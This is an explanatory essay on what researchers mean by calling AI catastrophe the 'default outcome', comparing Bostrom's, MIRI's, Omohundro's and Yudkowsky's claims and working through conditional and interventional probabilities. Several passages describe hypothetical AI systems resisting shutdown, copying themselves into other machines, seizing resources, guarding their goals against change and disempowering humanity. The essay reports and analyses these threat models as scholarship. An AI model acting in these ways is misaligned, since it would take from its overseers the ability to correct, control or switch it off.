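# What it means to call AI catastrophe the default outcome

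## The claim and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that catastrophe is its "default outcome". They mean, roughly, that machines far more intelligent than people would by default kill everyone or otherwise ruin humanity's future. Others reject the claim. The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about the word "default", which can mean what will happen or what would happen if nobody did anything about the danger.

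Two statements of the claim sound alike. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system would rapidly improve itself from modest abilities to far above the human level. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes the phrase to dispute the fear behind it. The other statement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, "human extinction is the default outcome" unless governments step in to halt development. MIRI published the text on its website in February 2025 and reposted it that August, as *The problem* (2025), on the discussion forum LessWrong.

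MIRI's statement is much stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible" default outcome, while MIRI calls extinction "the" default outcome. Bostrom attached no number to the phrase, but MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, which includes some futures that people survive.

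They also depend on different conditions. Bostrom's sentence is about what happens after an intelligence explosion. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, separates the claim that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion from the claim that the explosion is itself "a serious possibility". A reader who thinks an explosion very unlikely could accept Bostrom's sentence without worrying about it. MIRI's sentence starts earlier, with governments failing to act, so its 90% has to cover both the chance that somebody builds the dangerous system and the chance that the system then kills everyone. A reader could accept this sentence too and still expect humanity to survive, because she expects governments to act.

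MIRI does not always state the same condition. In the heading of its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI calls extinction the default consequence of artificial superintelligence, without mentioning governments. Elsewhere in *The Problem*, MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. That condition would no longer hold if the methods improved a great deal, even if no government acted.

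### The terms in the two statements

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Agar tells readers to take the term as "human extinction", but most definitions are wider. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares definitions based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability) and lost potential. Her examples of catastrophes without extinction include a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent.

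Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the definition. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of falling. If humanity's "potential" means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because a good future could still follow its fall. She takes this as a reason to measure potential by expected value, which the dictatorship has clearly reduced. Since existential catastrophe can include outcomes that humanity survives, estimates of its probability can be much higher than estimates of the probability of extinction.

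A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. MIRI's definition requires it to exceed humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The chess program Stockfish outplays any human but is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had a much wider range, but as Agar points out, it could not plan a trip to Christchurch even though it could name the city in an answer.

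In an intelligence explosion, a system rises from modest abilities to superintelligence in a short time. The supposed mechanism is feedback. A system that is good at AI research improves its own design, which makes it better at AI research, so it finds the next improvement sooner. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of them fit inside two years. If instead each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the gain in ability does not make up for it, the process slows down and there is no intelligence explosion.

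An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned otherwise. MIRI divides the problem of aligning a system into outer alignment, picking the right goal, and inner alignment, getting a particular goal into the system at all. An example from Bostrom, which Agar repeats, illustrates the outer problem. A system with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's faces into constant smiles. MIRI uses evolution to illustrate the inner problem. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it produced humans who care about sweet and fatty food, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people invented junk food.

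The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so this AI could be highly intelligent without being wise. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and it includes no estimate of how common such goals would be among the systems people build. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing.

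Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The sand counter and a machine that computes digits of pi have different goals, but each would make more progress if it stayed switched on and had more computers. Bostrom compares this to people filling out tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those aims.

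Researchers disagree about how much this claim can predict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent subgoal. He doubts that the idea is useful for prediction, because one cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks, though, that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the claim strong enough for the argument that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity.

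### What "default" means in ordinary use

In computing, a default is the setting that applies until someone changes it, such as the ringtone that comes with a new phone. If nine in ten buyers change the ringtone within a week, the factory ringtone is still the default, but a stranger's phone probably won't play it.

A rule can also be a default. For example, a library might lend books for three weeks unless a label on the cover gives a shorter time. A borrower who finds no label can assume she has three weeks, and that would still be true if most of the books had labels.

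People also use "default" to mean what they expect to happen. A commuter who says that by default she gets home at seven is telling her family when to expect her. If she gets home at nine on four evenings out of five, her statement is false. Her statement is about probability, unlike a statement about a phone's factory setting or a library's lending rule, because a person can know the setting or the rule without knowing how often it determines what happens.

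The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning, as Bostrom quotes him, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Like the default ringtone, these tendencies are present unless somebody intervenes, and the definition leaves open how often somebody will. The research group AI Impacts is unusually explicit about this. Its *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) assumes that nobody takes further special action to reduce the danger. The group calls this the default scenario and explains that it assumes inaction in order to inform decisions about whether to act, "not because such efforts are unlikely". A critic who replied that people will surely make such efforts would be disputing a claim AI Impacts had not made.

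MIRI's sentence combines the senses of "default" in the phone and commuter examples, since it describes what happens if nobody intervenes and also gives a probability. Bostrom's is harder to classify, because "plausible" could describe either how likely the catastrophe is or how sure he is that the default outcome would be catastrophe.

### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another. Suppose a cook heats a pan of milk on 1,000 mornings. She forgets the pan on 50 of them, and the milk boils over on 48 of those 50. She stays by the stove on the other 950, and the milk boils over on 19. The probability that the milk boils over given that she forgets the pan is 48 in 50, or 96%. If we don't know whether she forgot it, the probability is 67 in 1,000, or just under 7%.

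In symbols, P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, and

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

With A for "the milk boils over" and B for "the cook forgets it", this gives 0.048 / 0.05 = 0.96. To get from there to the plain probability of A one needs to know how likely B is, and also what happens when B is false:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B),

which here is 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.067. It is quite true that forgotten milk boils over by default, and also true that tomorrow's milk will probably be fine.

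MIRI's 90% is the probability of extinction if there is no aggressive policy response. An overall forecast also requires the probability of such a response and the probability of extinction despite it. As an illustration, if those were 50% and 10%, the overall probability of extinction would be 50%.

Agar makes this kind of complaint against Bostrom. He distinguishes two claims. The first is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of driving humanity extinct. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. He argues that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first claim, but that the second is the one that would justify delaying research. The logic is sound, but the conclusion that delay is unnecessary also requires such a superintelligence to be improbable, and for that Agar relies on what he expects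 engineers to achieve. He compares controlling a superintelligence to extending the range of electric cars, a problem that nobody has fully solved but that people may reasonably expect to solve in the normal course of work. Agar therefore includes a solution to the control problem in the ordinary course of events, while Bostrom worries that there won't be one.

A condition can also be evidence about what came before it. If the cook tends to wander off on mornings when the flame is low, the 96% comes mostly from low flames and understates the risk if a telephone call took her away from a high one. Greaves distinguishes conditioning from counterfactual imaging. Conditioning on an event gives the probabilities that are right for someone who learns that it has occurred. Counterfactual imaging gives the probabilities that would hold if the event came about, without treating it as evidence about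 what came before. In her example, a dictatorship is secretly permanent and the public finds out. The discovery is dreadful news, but it makes nothing worse, since the dictatorship was already permanent.

The condition "if governments do not intervene" is ambiguous in the same way. Governments might do nothing because no alarming accident had occurred, and their inaction would then be some evidence that the systems were safer than people had feared. Alternatively, one can assume that the danger is exactly what it is now and that governments do nothing. The probability of catastrophe may differ between the two cases, and the word "default" alone does not specify which is meant.

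The baseline of the claim is the set of conditions a speaker holds fixed when saying what will happen by default. One possible baseline is that an intelligence explosion occurs, and another is that governments do not act. A careful person could expect catastrophe under either one but not the other, so one has to know which baseline is meant before agreeing or disagreeing that catastrophe is the default outcome.

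## Four baselines that "default" can assume

Writers on AI risk use "default" with at least four different baselines. In the forecast reading, the default outcome is the most likely one, given how people will probably respond. If a forecaster expects a bad accident to frighten governments into strict regulation, her estimate of the risk already accounts for that regulation. The shorthand p(doom) uses this baseline. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and adds that people who use the term disagree about what counts as doom.

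Nearly any news can change this kind of forecast, including a treaty, an election or a new way of training AI systems. The outcome will eventually be known, but a single outcome is poor evidence of whether 20% was a sensible estimate.

On the business-as-usual reading, the default is what happens if concern, methods and policy stay as they are now. A treaty that governments sign tomorrow should lower the forecast risk of catastrophe, but it has no direct bearing on what would have happened without it. Estimating this default requires evidence about how today's methods would work on much more capable systems, which is hard to get. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of work. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he said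 that the success of alignment methods on current systems was not much evidence about later ones. His original worry was about overseeing systems whose arguments people struggle to follow, and he did not think systems had reached that point.

Business as usual also changes over time. AI methods and policies in 2026 differ from those in 2014, so a writer who repeats a sentence from 2014 word for word may be making a different claim.

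On the no-safety-effort reading, the default is what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent catastrophe. This excludes even the safety work people are doing today. A developer could gather some evidence about this baseline by training a model with and without safety training and comparing the results. Companies' record of fixing dangerous faults for commercial reasons is also relevant evidence, because they would presumably keep doing so.

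On the unguided-optimization reading, "default" means what a powerful optimizer, a system that searches for the actions that best serve some goal, would do if nobody had succeeded in choosing its goals. People may have tried hard to choose them and failed. If people made no effort but got a system with decent goals by luck, this baseline would not apply.

Much of the evidence about unguided optimization is theoretical, such as arguments about which goals would give a system reasons to seize resources. Observations of real systems mostly bear on whether developers will build such an optimizer. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student, doubted that they would in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He described the classic argument as saying that a very capable general intelligence given the wrong objective would cause a catastrophe. He replied that training gives a neural network a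 bundle of heuristics that tended to earn reward, and that the network follows these rather than searching for whatever would earn the most. If he was right, the classic argument could be valid and still not describe the systems people build. He added that this mainly made him less confident in the existing arguments for danger, and was not itself much of an argument for safety.

Business as usual, no safety effort and unguided optimization are counterfactual readings of "default", since each describes a world that may differ from the one the speaker expects.

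### The forecast as a weighted sum

A forecast has to cover every level of effort that people might make. Write C for catastrophe and e for a level of effort. Then

P(C) = Σₑ P(C | e) × P(e),

where the sum runs over all the levels. This is the rule from the boiling milk, extended to any number of cases.

P(C | no effort) is the risk in the futures where people in fact make no effort. Their reason for making none may itself be related to the risk, so this probability is not a reliable number for the no-safety-effort reading. In the same way, a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

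The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from forcing it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y for someone who observes that X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an outside intervention forces X to that value. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) uses the distinction because epidemiologists usually want to advise on public health measures, which are interventions. Greaves's distinction between conditioning and imaging is much the same.

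In medicine, for example, patients who want a treatment differ from those who refuse it. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that this is because the choice usually depends on their state of health. If the sickest patients choose surgery, surgical patients may die more often than the rest even if surgery helps every patient who has it. Statisticians call this confounding, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines as disagreement between what follows from observing something and what follows from doing it.

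### A worked example

The same thing can happen with safety effort. Suppose, purely for illustration, that alignment is either hard or easy, with probability 0.5 each. People can partly tell which, so they make a serious effort with probability 0.9 if it is hard and only 0.3 if it is easy. In 1,000 imagined futures, the numbers come out like this:

| Alignment | Serious effort? | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
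|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 450 | 0.3 | 135 |
| Hard | No | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Easy | Yes | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | No | 350 | 0.1 | 35 |

There are 215 catastrophes, so the forecast is 21.5%.

Now suppose an observer learns only that nobody made the effort. That leaves 400 futures, 80 of which end in catastrophe, so the risk is 20%. Learning this slightly lowers the observer's estimate of the risk, even though it sounds like bad news. Alignment was easy in 350 of those 400 futures, which is usually why people made no effort.

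Removing the effort is different. It leaves 500 hard futures and 500 easy ones, and nobody makes an effort in any of them. The hard futures produce 450 catastrophes and the easy ones 50, so the risk is 50%. In symbols,

P(C | no effort) = 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.20

P(C | do(no effort)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50.

Both lines use the same risks, 0.9 and 0.1, and differ only in their weights. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general rule for converting one set of weights into the other. The rule multiplies each case's weight by the probability of the observed action in that case, divided by the action's overall probability. The resulting factor is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for the hard futures and 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 for the easy ones.

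One person can consistently hold all three numbers. She thinks catastrophe is unlikely, at 21.5%. If she learned that nobody had made a serious effort, she would lower her estimate slightly, to 20%. She would still strongly oppose abolishing the effort, because that would raise the risk to 50%.

In the example, a serious safety effort cuts the risk from 90% to 30% when alignment is hard and from 10% to zero when it is easy. Yet the overall risk is higher in futures with a serious effort (135 in 600, or 22.5%) than in futures without one (20%), so a careless reader would conclude that safety work is harmful. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

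The other mistake is to put the wrong numbers into the weighted sum. The risk would be 15% with a serious effort in all 1,000 futures, and 50% with no effort in any of them. Weighting these by the 60% chance of a serious effort gives 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.29, well above the correct 21.5%. The result is too high because the calculation ignores that people try harder when the danger is greater. A forecaster who starts from the risk without any effort, and then discounts it for the chance that people will make one, can overestimate the risk in the same way.

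The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose fierce competition makes companies both neglect safety and release systems before they understand them. Low safety effort is then a sign of a dangerous world, and the risk when we observe it could be higher than the risk if we removed effort in an average world. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the difference between observing and intervening can in principle be arbitrarily large, and only assumptions about what causes what connect the two. Inferring one risk from the other therefore requires a view about why people put effort into safety when they do.

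The table has only two levels of effort, none and serious, so it has no row for business as usual. If present effort is between the two, keeping it there in every future would presumably give a risk between 15% and 50%. The table also has no row for unguided optimization, because it does not separate futures where developers succeeded in choosing a system's goals from those where they failed.

### How likely a default outcome has to be

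Even when speakers agree on the baseline, they may disagree about how probable an outcome must be to count as the default. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe 40%, a flourishing future 35%, and a future much like the present 25%. Catastrophe is the most likely of the three, but she thinks it probably won't happen. If she merges the other two outcomes into "survival", catastrophe is no longer the most likely. Whether catastrophe counts as "most likely" therefore depends on how she groups the other outcomes, unlike whether its probability is more than half.

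Shah uses "by default" to mean something like "probably". He told 80,000 Hours that the arguments for catastrophic misalignment make it plausible enough to justify significant effort to avert it, but that none of them makes him expect it by default. Bostrom's phrase "a plausible default outcome" combines two words that Shah contrasts. They don't obviously disagree, since Bostrom may have meant only that the outcome should be taken seriously.

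The same interview shows how easily a conversation can shift between baselines. The host, Rob Wiblin, writes that most safety researchers expect AI systems to acquire disastrously wrong goals unless people make "a massive effort", and he introduces Shah as an exception. But in their discussion, Shah is optimistic given the ordinary alignment work that AI companies are already doing. Both predictions could be right, since one is about a world without a massive effort and the other is about a world with a good deal of effort. Shah still seems to really disagree with most safety researchers, because he doubts that the usual training methods would give AI systems the ambitious long-term goals that a takeover requires.

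People also use "default" to mean "unless somebody prevents it", with no claim about how likely prevention is. In the worked example, catastrophe without any effort to prevent it is 90% likely if alignment is hard and very unlikely if it is easy. The 50% estimate averages the two cases because we don't know which is real. Someone else might say 50% because she thinks either outcome would be equally likely however much anyone knew about the problem. Research showing that alignment is hard would raise the first estimate to 90% but leave hers at 50%.

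### Whether anybody builds it

*P(doom|AGI) is high*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum subtitled "why the default outcome of AGI is doom", makes a claim that is conditional on somebody building AGI. The vertical bar in the title marks this condition. The writer pointed this out in the comments after a critic took the claim to be that humanity was doomed by default. The writer was "reasonably optimistic that we can just stop building AGI" and was campaigning for a worldwide moratorium.

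If the risk is 90% once somebody builds AGI, and the chance that anybody builds it is 30%, then the overall risk from AGI is 27%. A person with those numbers could say "doom is the default" at a rally for a moratorium on AGI and still save for retirement. She supports the moratorium because the risk would be so high if AGI were built.

The condition "if somebody builds AGI" is ambiguous in the same way as "if governments do not intervene". Learning that a company had built AGI could be reassuring if governments would have stopped the work at clear signs of danger, or worrying if they had tried to stop it and failed. Merely supposing that somebody builds it gives no evidence of either.

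### What zero effort would be

Anyone using the no-safety-effort reading has to say what the missing effort is. In 2019 Asya Bergal, interviewing Shah for AI Impacts, asked how confident he was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". He said roughly 90%, but the figure was then reported in different terms. The published summary described it as the chance that, even without additional intervention from "current longtermists" (people who give great weight to the distant future), AI would not cause human extinction by adversarially optimizing against people. The LessWrong post *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* described it as the chance that AI systems would be safe "without additional intervention".

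A commenter on the post pointed out that these were different claims and that one number was unlikely to fit them all. If the chance of avoiding extinction and the chance of AI being safe in every respect are both 90%, then there is almost no chance of AI doing terrible harm without killing everyone. Shah agreed that the wording about longtermists and extinction was the best. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, since he might have said 80% or 95% to a slightly different question.

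Shah's baseline excludes only longtermists, so it still includes a lot of safety effort. He expected AI to develop gradually, with systems failing in small ways first and AI researchers then fixing the underlying problems. He gave the example of fairness, where people noticed that AI systems were unfair and then did a large amount of research on it. He also thought the institutions developing AI would be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. A baseline that also excluded other engineers' ordinary caution would be much more dangerous, but it could equally be called the "default".

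It is not clear that anyone could remove all safety effort. Training a language model to follow instructions makes it better at doing what its users intend, and also makes it a product that people will pay for. If this training counts as safety effort, AI companies in a world without safety effort would have hardly anything to sell, and might never earn enough to build a dangerous system. If it doesn't count, the zero-effort baseline includes some of the most useful alignment work that anyone does.

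Shah's later description of his work suggests that the line is hard to draw inside a company too. He told Wiblin that everyday alignment research, in which people look for what is going wrong in current and coming models and fix it, looks very similar to research on making models more capable. A model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, including safety, speed, following instructions and speaking several languages. A change that engineers make to meet one constraint has unexpected side effects on others. Some safety measures are easier to separate, such as filters outside the model, which engineers can adjust without changing the model itself. An experimenter could switch off a filter and measure the difference fairly cleanly, but if she removed the safety work from Gemini itself, she could not expect the rest of the product to stay the same.

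Statisticians have a version of this problem. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019) uses the example of obesity and cancer. A person can lose weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and "the effect of losing weight" makes good sense only if the method doesn't matter. In the simplest case that the paper proves, every way of setting a person's weight to a given value has the same effect on cancer, because the intervention in that model can affect cancer only through weight. Exercise probably affects cancer in other ways too. Removing safety effort would likewise have other effects, because it would change how well AI systems work, how many people use them and how fast companies can afford to build new ones. "Do(no effort)" in the worked example can therefore mean several quite different interventions, each of which could have its own probability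 of catastrophe.

A baseline of zero safety effort also depends on whether motive or effect makes something a safety effort. Shah recalled that two or three years before his interview, people liked the idea of adding more writing about alignment to training data, so that models would become better at helping with alignment research. By the end of 2025, he thought researchers would rather filter such writing out, because it might teach a model to play the part of a malicious AI or tell it in detail about the safeguards it would have to evade. If safety effort includes everything done with that motive, a world without it also lacks well-meant mistakes like this one. If only measures that improve safety count, nobody can say exactly what zero effort is until they know which measures work.

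The no-safety-effort reading can still be useful, but a speaker who uses it should say what she is taking away, such as a particular stage of training or the work of a particular group of people. The 50% in the worked example depends on the assumption that safety effort is either entirely present or entirely absent.

### Warnings that people heed

A warning can change the outcome it predicts. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "suicidal prophecy", a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it untrue. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes it as the mirror image of a self-fulfilling prophecy such as a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly think a bank is insolvent withdraw their money and so make it insolvent. He proposes testing for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something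 else, and the same test works for warnings.

Suppose a scientist announces that AI will cause a catastrophe. Governments believe her and impose strict controls, which prevent the catastrophe. Her announcement, taken as a forecast, was false. If she had announced that AI would cause a catastrophe unless governments imposed controls, the same events would not have contradicted her, because her claim would have been about what happens without controls.

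If a warning in the worked example persuades people to make a serious effort whether alignment is hard or easy, the overall risk drops from 21.5% to 15%, and the old forecast is out of date. The risk if the effort were removed is still 50%. The warning makes an effort more likely, but it doesn't make alignment easier or change any of the risks in the table.

A forecaster can try to allow for the effect of her own forecast. Suppose the risk is 50% without a serious effort and 15% with one, and the probability of an effort equals the risk she announces, whether alignment is hard or easy. If she announces 50%, the true risk falls to 32.5%. If she announces 20%, an effort is less likely and the true risk is 43%. Her forecast r is correct only if r = 0.5 − 0.35r, which gives about 37%. But if people make an effort only when the announced risk is at least 40%, no forecast is correct, because announcing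 less than 40% leaves the risk at 50% and announcing 40% or more reduces it to 15%. She could still truthfully publish the two conditional risks.

For this reason, *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends that forecasters begin a prediction with "if no action is taken, then". It also discusses the opposite danger, that a widely trusted gloomy forecast could lead people to give up and so help bring about what it predicts. A conditional warning leaves people a reason to act, provided they believe acting would help.

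After an event, it can be hard to tell a warning that worked from one that was mistaken. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes this problem in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price is a public estimate of probability. If a market gives a candidate an 85% chance and she loses, the forecast may have helped cause her defeat by making her supporters complacent, though people would naturally conclude that the market was wrong. The paper discusses Brexit and the 2016 American election in these terms but does not claim that they prove the effect.

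Experiments can sometimes settle such questions. Biggs describes studies in which doctors give some patients a painkiller openly and others the same drug secretly through a drip. Any difference in pain between the groups comes from what the patients believe. Nobody can run a similar experiment on a civilisation by giving the warning to one half and keeping it from the other.

Evidence can still count against a counterfactual warning. In the worked example, someone who sees a serious effort thinks it 75% likely that alignment is hard. If humanity then survives, she should lower that to about 68%, because survival is somewhat more likely when alignment is easy. Survival without any effort would be far stronger evidence, cutting the probability that alignment is hard from 12.5% to under 2%. People who heed a warning therefore learn little from surviving about whether they needed to heed it.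 They would learn more by testing the systems with the safeguards switched off, in a setting where the systems could do no harm.

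## How the meaning of "default" changed from 2008 to 2026

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes an early version of the claim without using the word "default". Omohundro posted the paper online in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals would not necessarily be harmless. The paper introduced the "drives" that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", which Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design".

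Omohundro's main example was a chess robot. Ron Arkin, who spoke on the ethics of military robots at the same conference, had suggested that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his March 2008 talk, that even a chess robot would behave badly "unless a chess-playing robot is designed very carefully". He argued that it would do several harmful things nobody had programmed it to do. It would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources even if that hurt people.

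The argument relies on self-improvement. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving from one city to the next, using up fuel without ever being better off by its own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that is safe from all such losses must act as if it maximizes expected utility, which is the average of its scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Omohundro inferred that a system able to rewrite itself would look for weaknesses of this kind and remove them where it had the resources to, even if no competitor was exploiting them yet. It would then protect its scoring of outcomes from change, because a later version with different scores would work against its present goal.

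Omohundro said his argument applied to neural networks, theorem provers and other kinds of system. His baseline is a lack of careful design, a version of the no-safety-effort reading. The builders of the chess robot did give it a goal, and the trouble comes from everything they left out. He also thought some countermeasures were hopeless. For example, a system given an aversion to changing its own code might build other programs to do the modified computations. He preferred to let systems improve themselves and to work on what their goals would be. He was confident about what carelessly designed systems would do, but did not estimate how many designers would be careless.

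The EA Forum wiki entry *Basic AI drive*, a later summary of Omohundro's claim, adds the word "default". It defines a drive as a tendency that virtually any AI system should have "by default unless explicitly counteracted by human designers". "By default" adds no meaning there, since "unless" already conveys it. "Virtually any AI system" broadens the claim, because Omohundro had restricted it to sufficiently advanced systems.

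Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, was warier of general predictions. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he warned against asking what "AIs" will want, because possible minds differ so widely. He thought the task was instead to pick out one powerful optimizer that people had sound reasons to expect would have good effects.

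Yudkowsky divided the ways of failing at this into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the programmers choose the wrong target. His example was a programmer who builds communism into an AI because he expects it to make people happy. If he is wrong, the AI has no way to correct the mistake, because its goal is communism rather than happiness. In a technical failure, "the code does not do what you think it does", even though the machine executes it faithfully. Yudkowsky's example was a story he warned might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 new photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognize the weather, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the forest photographs on sunny days.

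His other example of technical failure was a real proposal made in 2001 by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then make this the basis of more powerful machines' values. Yudkowsky answered that a network trained on smiling faces might also respond to tiny molecular pictures of smiles, and that a superintelligence could fill the galaxy with those. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test.

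Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter. He complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular algorithm. They disagreed partly about how widely the smile problem applies. If it affects only one kind of network, engineers can choose another kind, but if it affects any goal that a machine learns from examples, it is nearly as general as Omohundro's drives.

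Yudkowsky's baseline fits the unguided-optimization reading because the programmers he describes try to choose a goal for the AI and fail. He thought the resulting AI could be fatal, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". But he gave no probability, and he wrote of one such failure, "I do not say this is inevitable".

In a response printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a shortened version of the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen read the piece as a fairly moderate warning. In his summary, anyone who makes strongly utopian or dystopian predictions about superhuman AI commits what Yudkowsky called the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the inference that a powerful intelligence will do something because it could. Allen complained that Yudkowsky said too little about engineering. He thought the risks might be quite different if superhuman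 AI developed out of self-driving cars rather than military robots, so he was in effect asking for a baseline that specified engineering methods.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he described, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They thought the weak claim was almost certainly true. For example, a machine built only to play chess would get better at chess each time it improved itself or gained resources, so each of these steps would be consistent with its original programming.

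Armstrong and colleagues checked the strong claim against human behaviour and found that it needs extra assumptions. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, humans should show the same drives. Omohundro had cited human self-improvement as evidence for his view, and in his talk put the size of the self-improvement industry at $8 billion. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people who don't want to improve themselves should then count as evidence against it. Many people reject high-powered careers, and some avoid becoming more rational on principle. So the strong claim requires either that superintelligent AIs would differ in motivation from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. One of these may well be true, but Armstrong and colleagues found no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper.

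They also doubted that the theorem about expected utility would put much pressure on an agent to become a maximizer. An agent that does not yet maximize anything might consider it dangerous to start, because it could permanently lose values it had failed to write into its scores. It might also have little to gain. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money to the same trick again and again, and an AI that was equally hard to fool could tolerate its small losses. The pressure would be greatest where competitors were looking for weaknesses to exploit. Even then, an agent with the drives would be dangerous only if they were so strong that it would sacrifice human lives to satisfy them.

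Armstrong and colleagues made the same distinction about a claim they attributed to Yudkowsky and others, that generic AIs would behave dangerously unless their makers programmed them exceptionally well. They considered it solid that any AI could behave dangerously, but thought the likelihood needed more argument. They added one piece of evidence for both versions of the claim. Critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and each time the claim's defenders had found a flaw. This is decent evidence that the problem has no easy solution, though the defenders were not neutral. It is weaker evidence about how a typical AI would behave, because a danger can be hard to rule out and still be rare.

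Calling an outcome the default means more than that it could happen, so any default claim needs something like the strong version. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Omohundro's paper was much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also thought it was useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand in economics. A designer could explain how a particular system departs from the model and whether that makes the system safer.

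### What happened to Bostrom's "plausible"

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" He argued from the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the advantage of being first that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Here "default" means the outcome if the explosion happens and, more or less, if no one succeeds in choosing the system's goals.

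"Plausible" seems to be a deliberate hedge. Earlier in the book, Bostrom wrote that a wide range of outcomes might each have a significant chance, "including extremely good outcomes and outcomes that are as bad as human extinction". Brundage (2015) quoted this passage in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a favourable review in the journal *Futures*. Yet when he summarized the book's argument, he wrote that the default outcome of developing superintelligence is "likely to be catastrophic".

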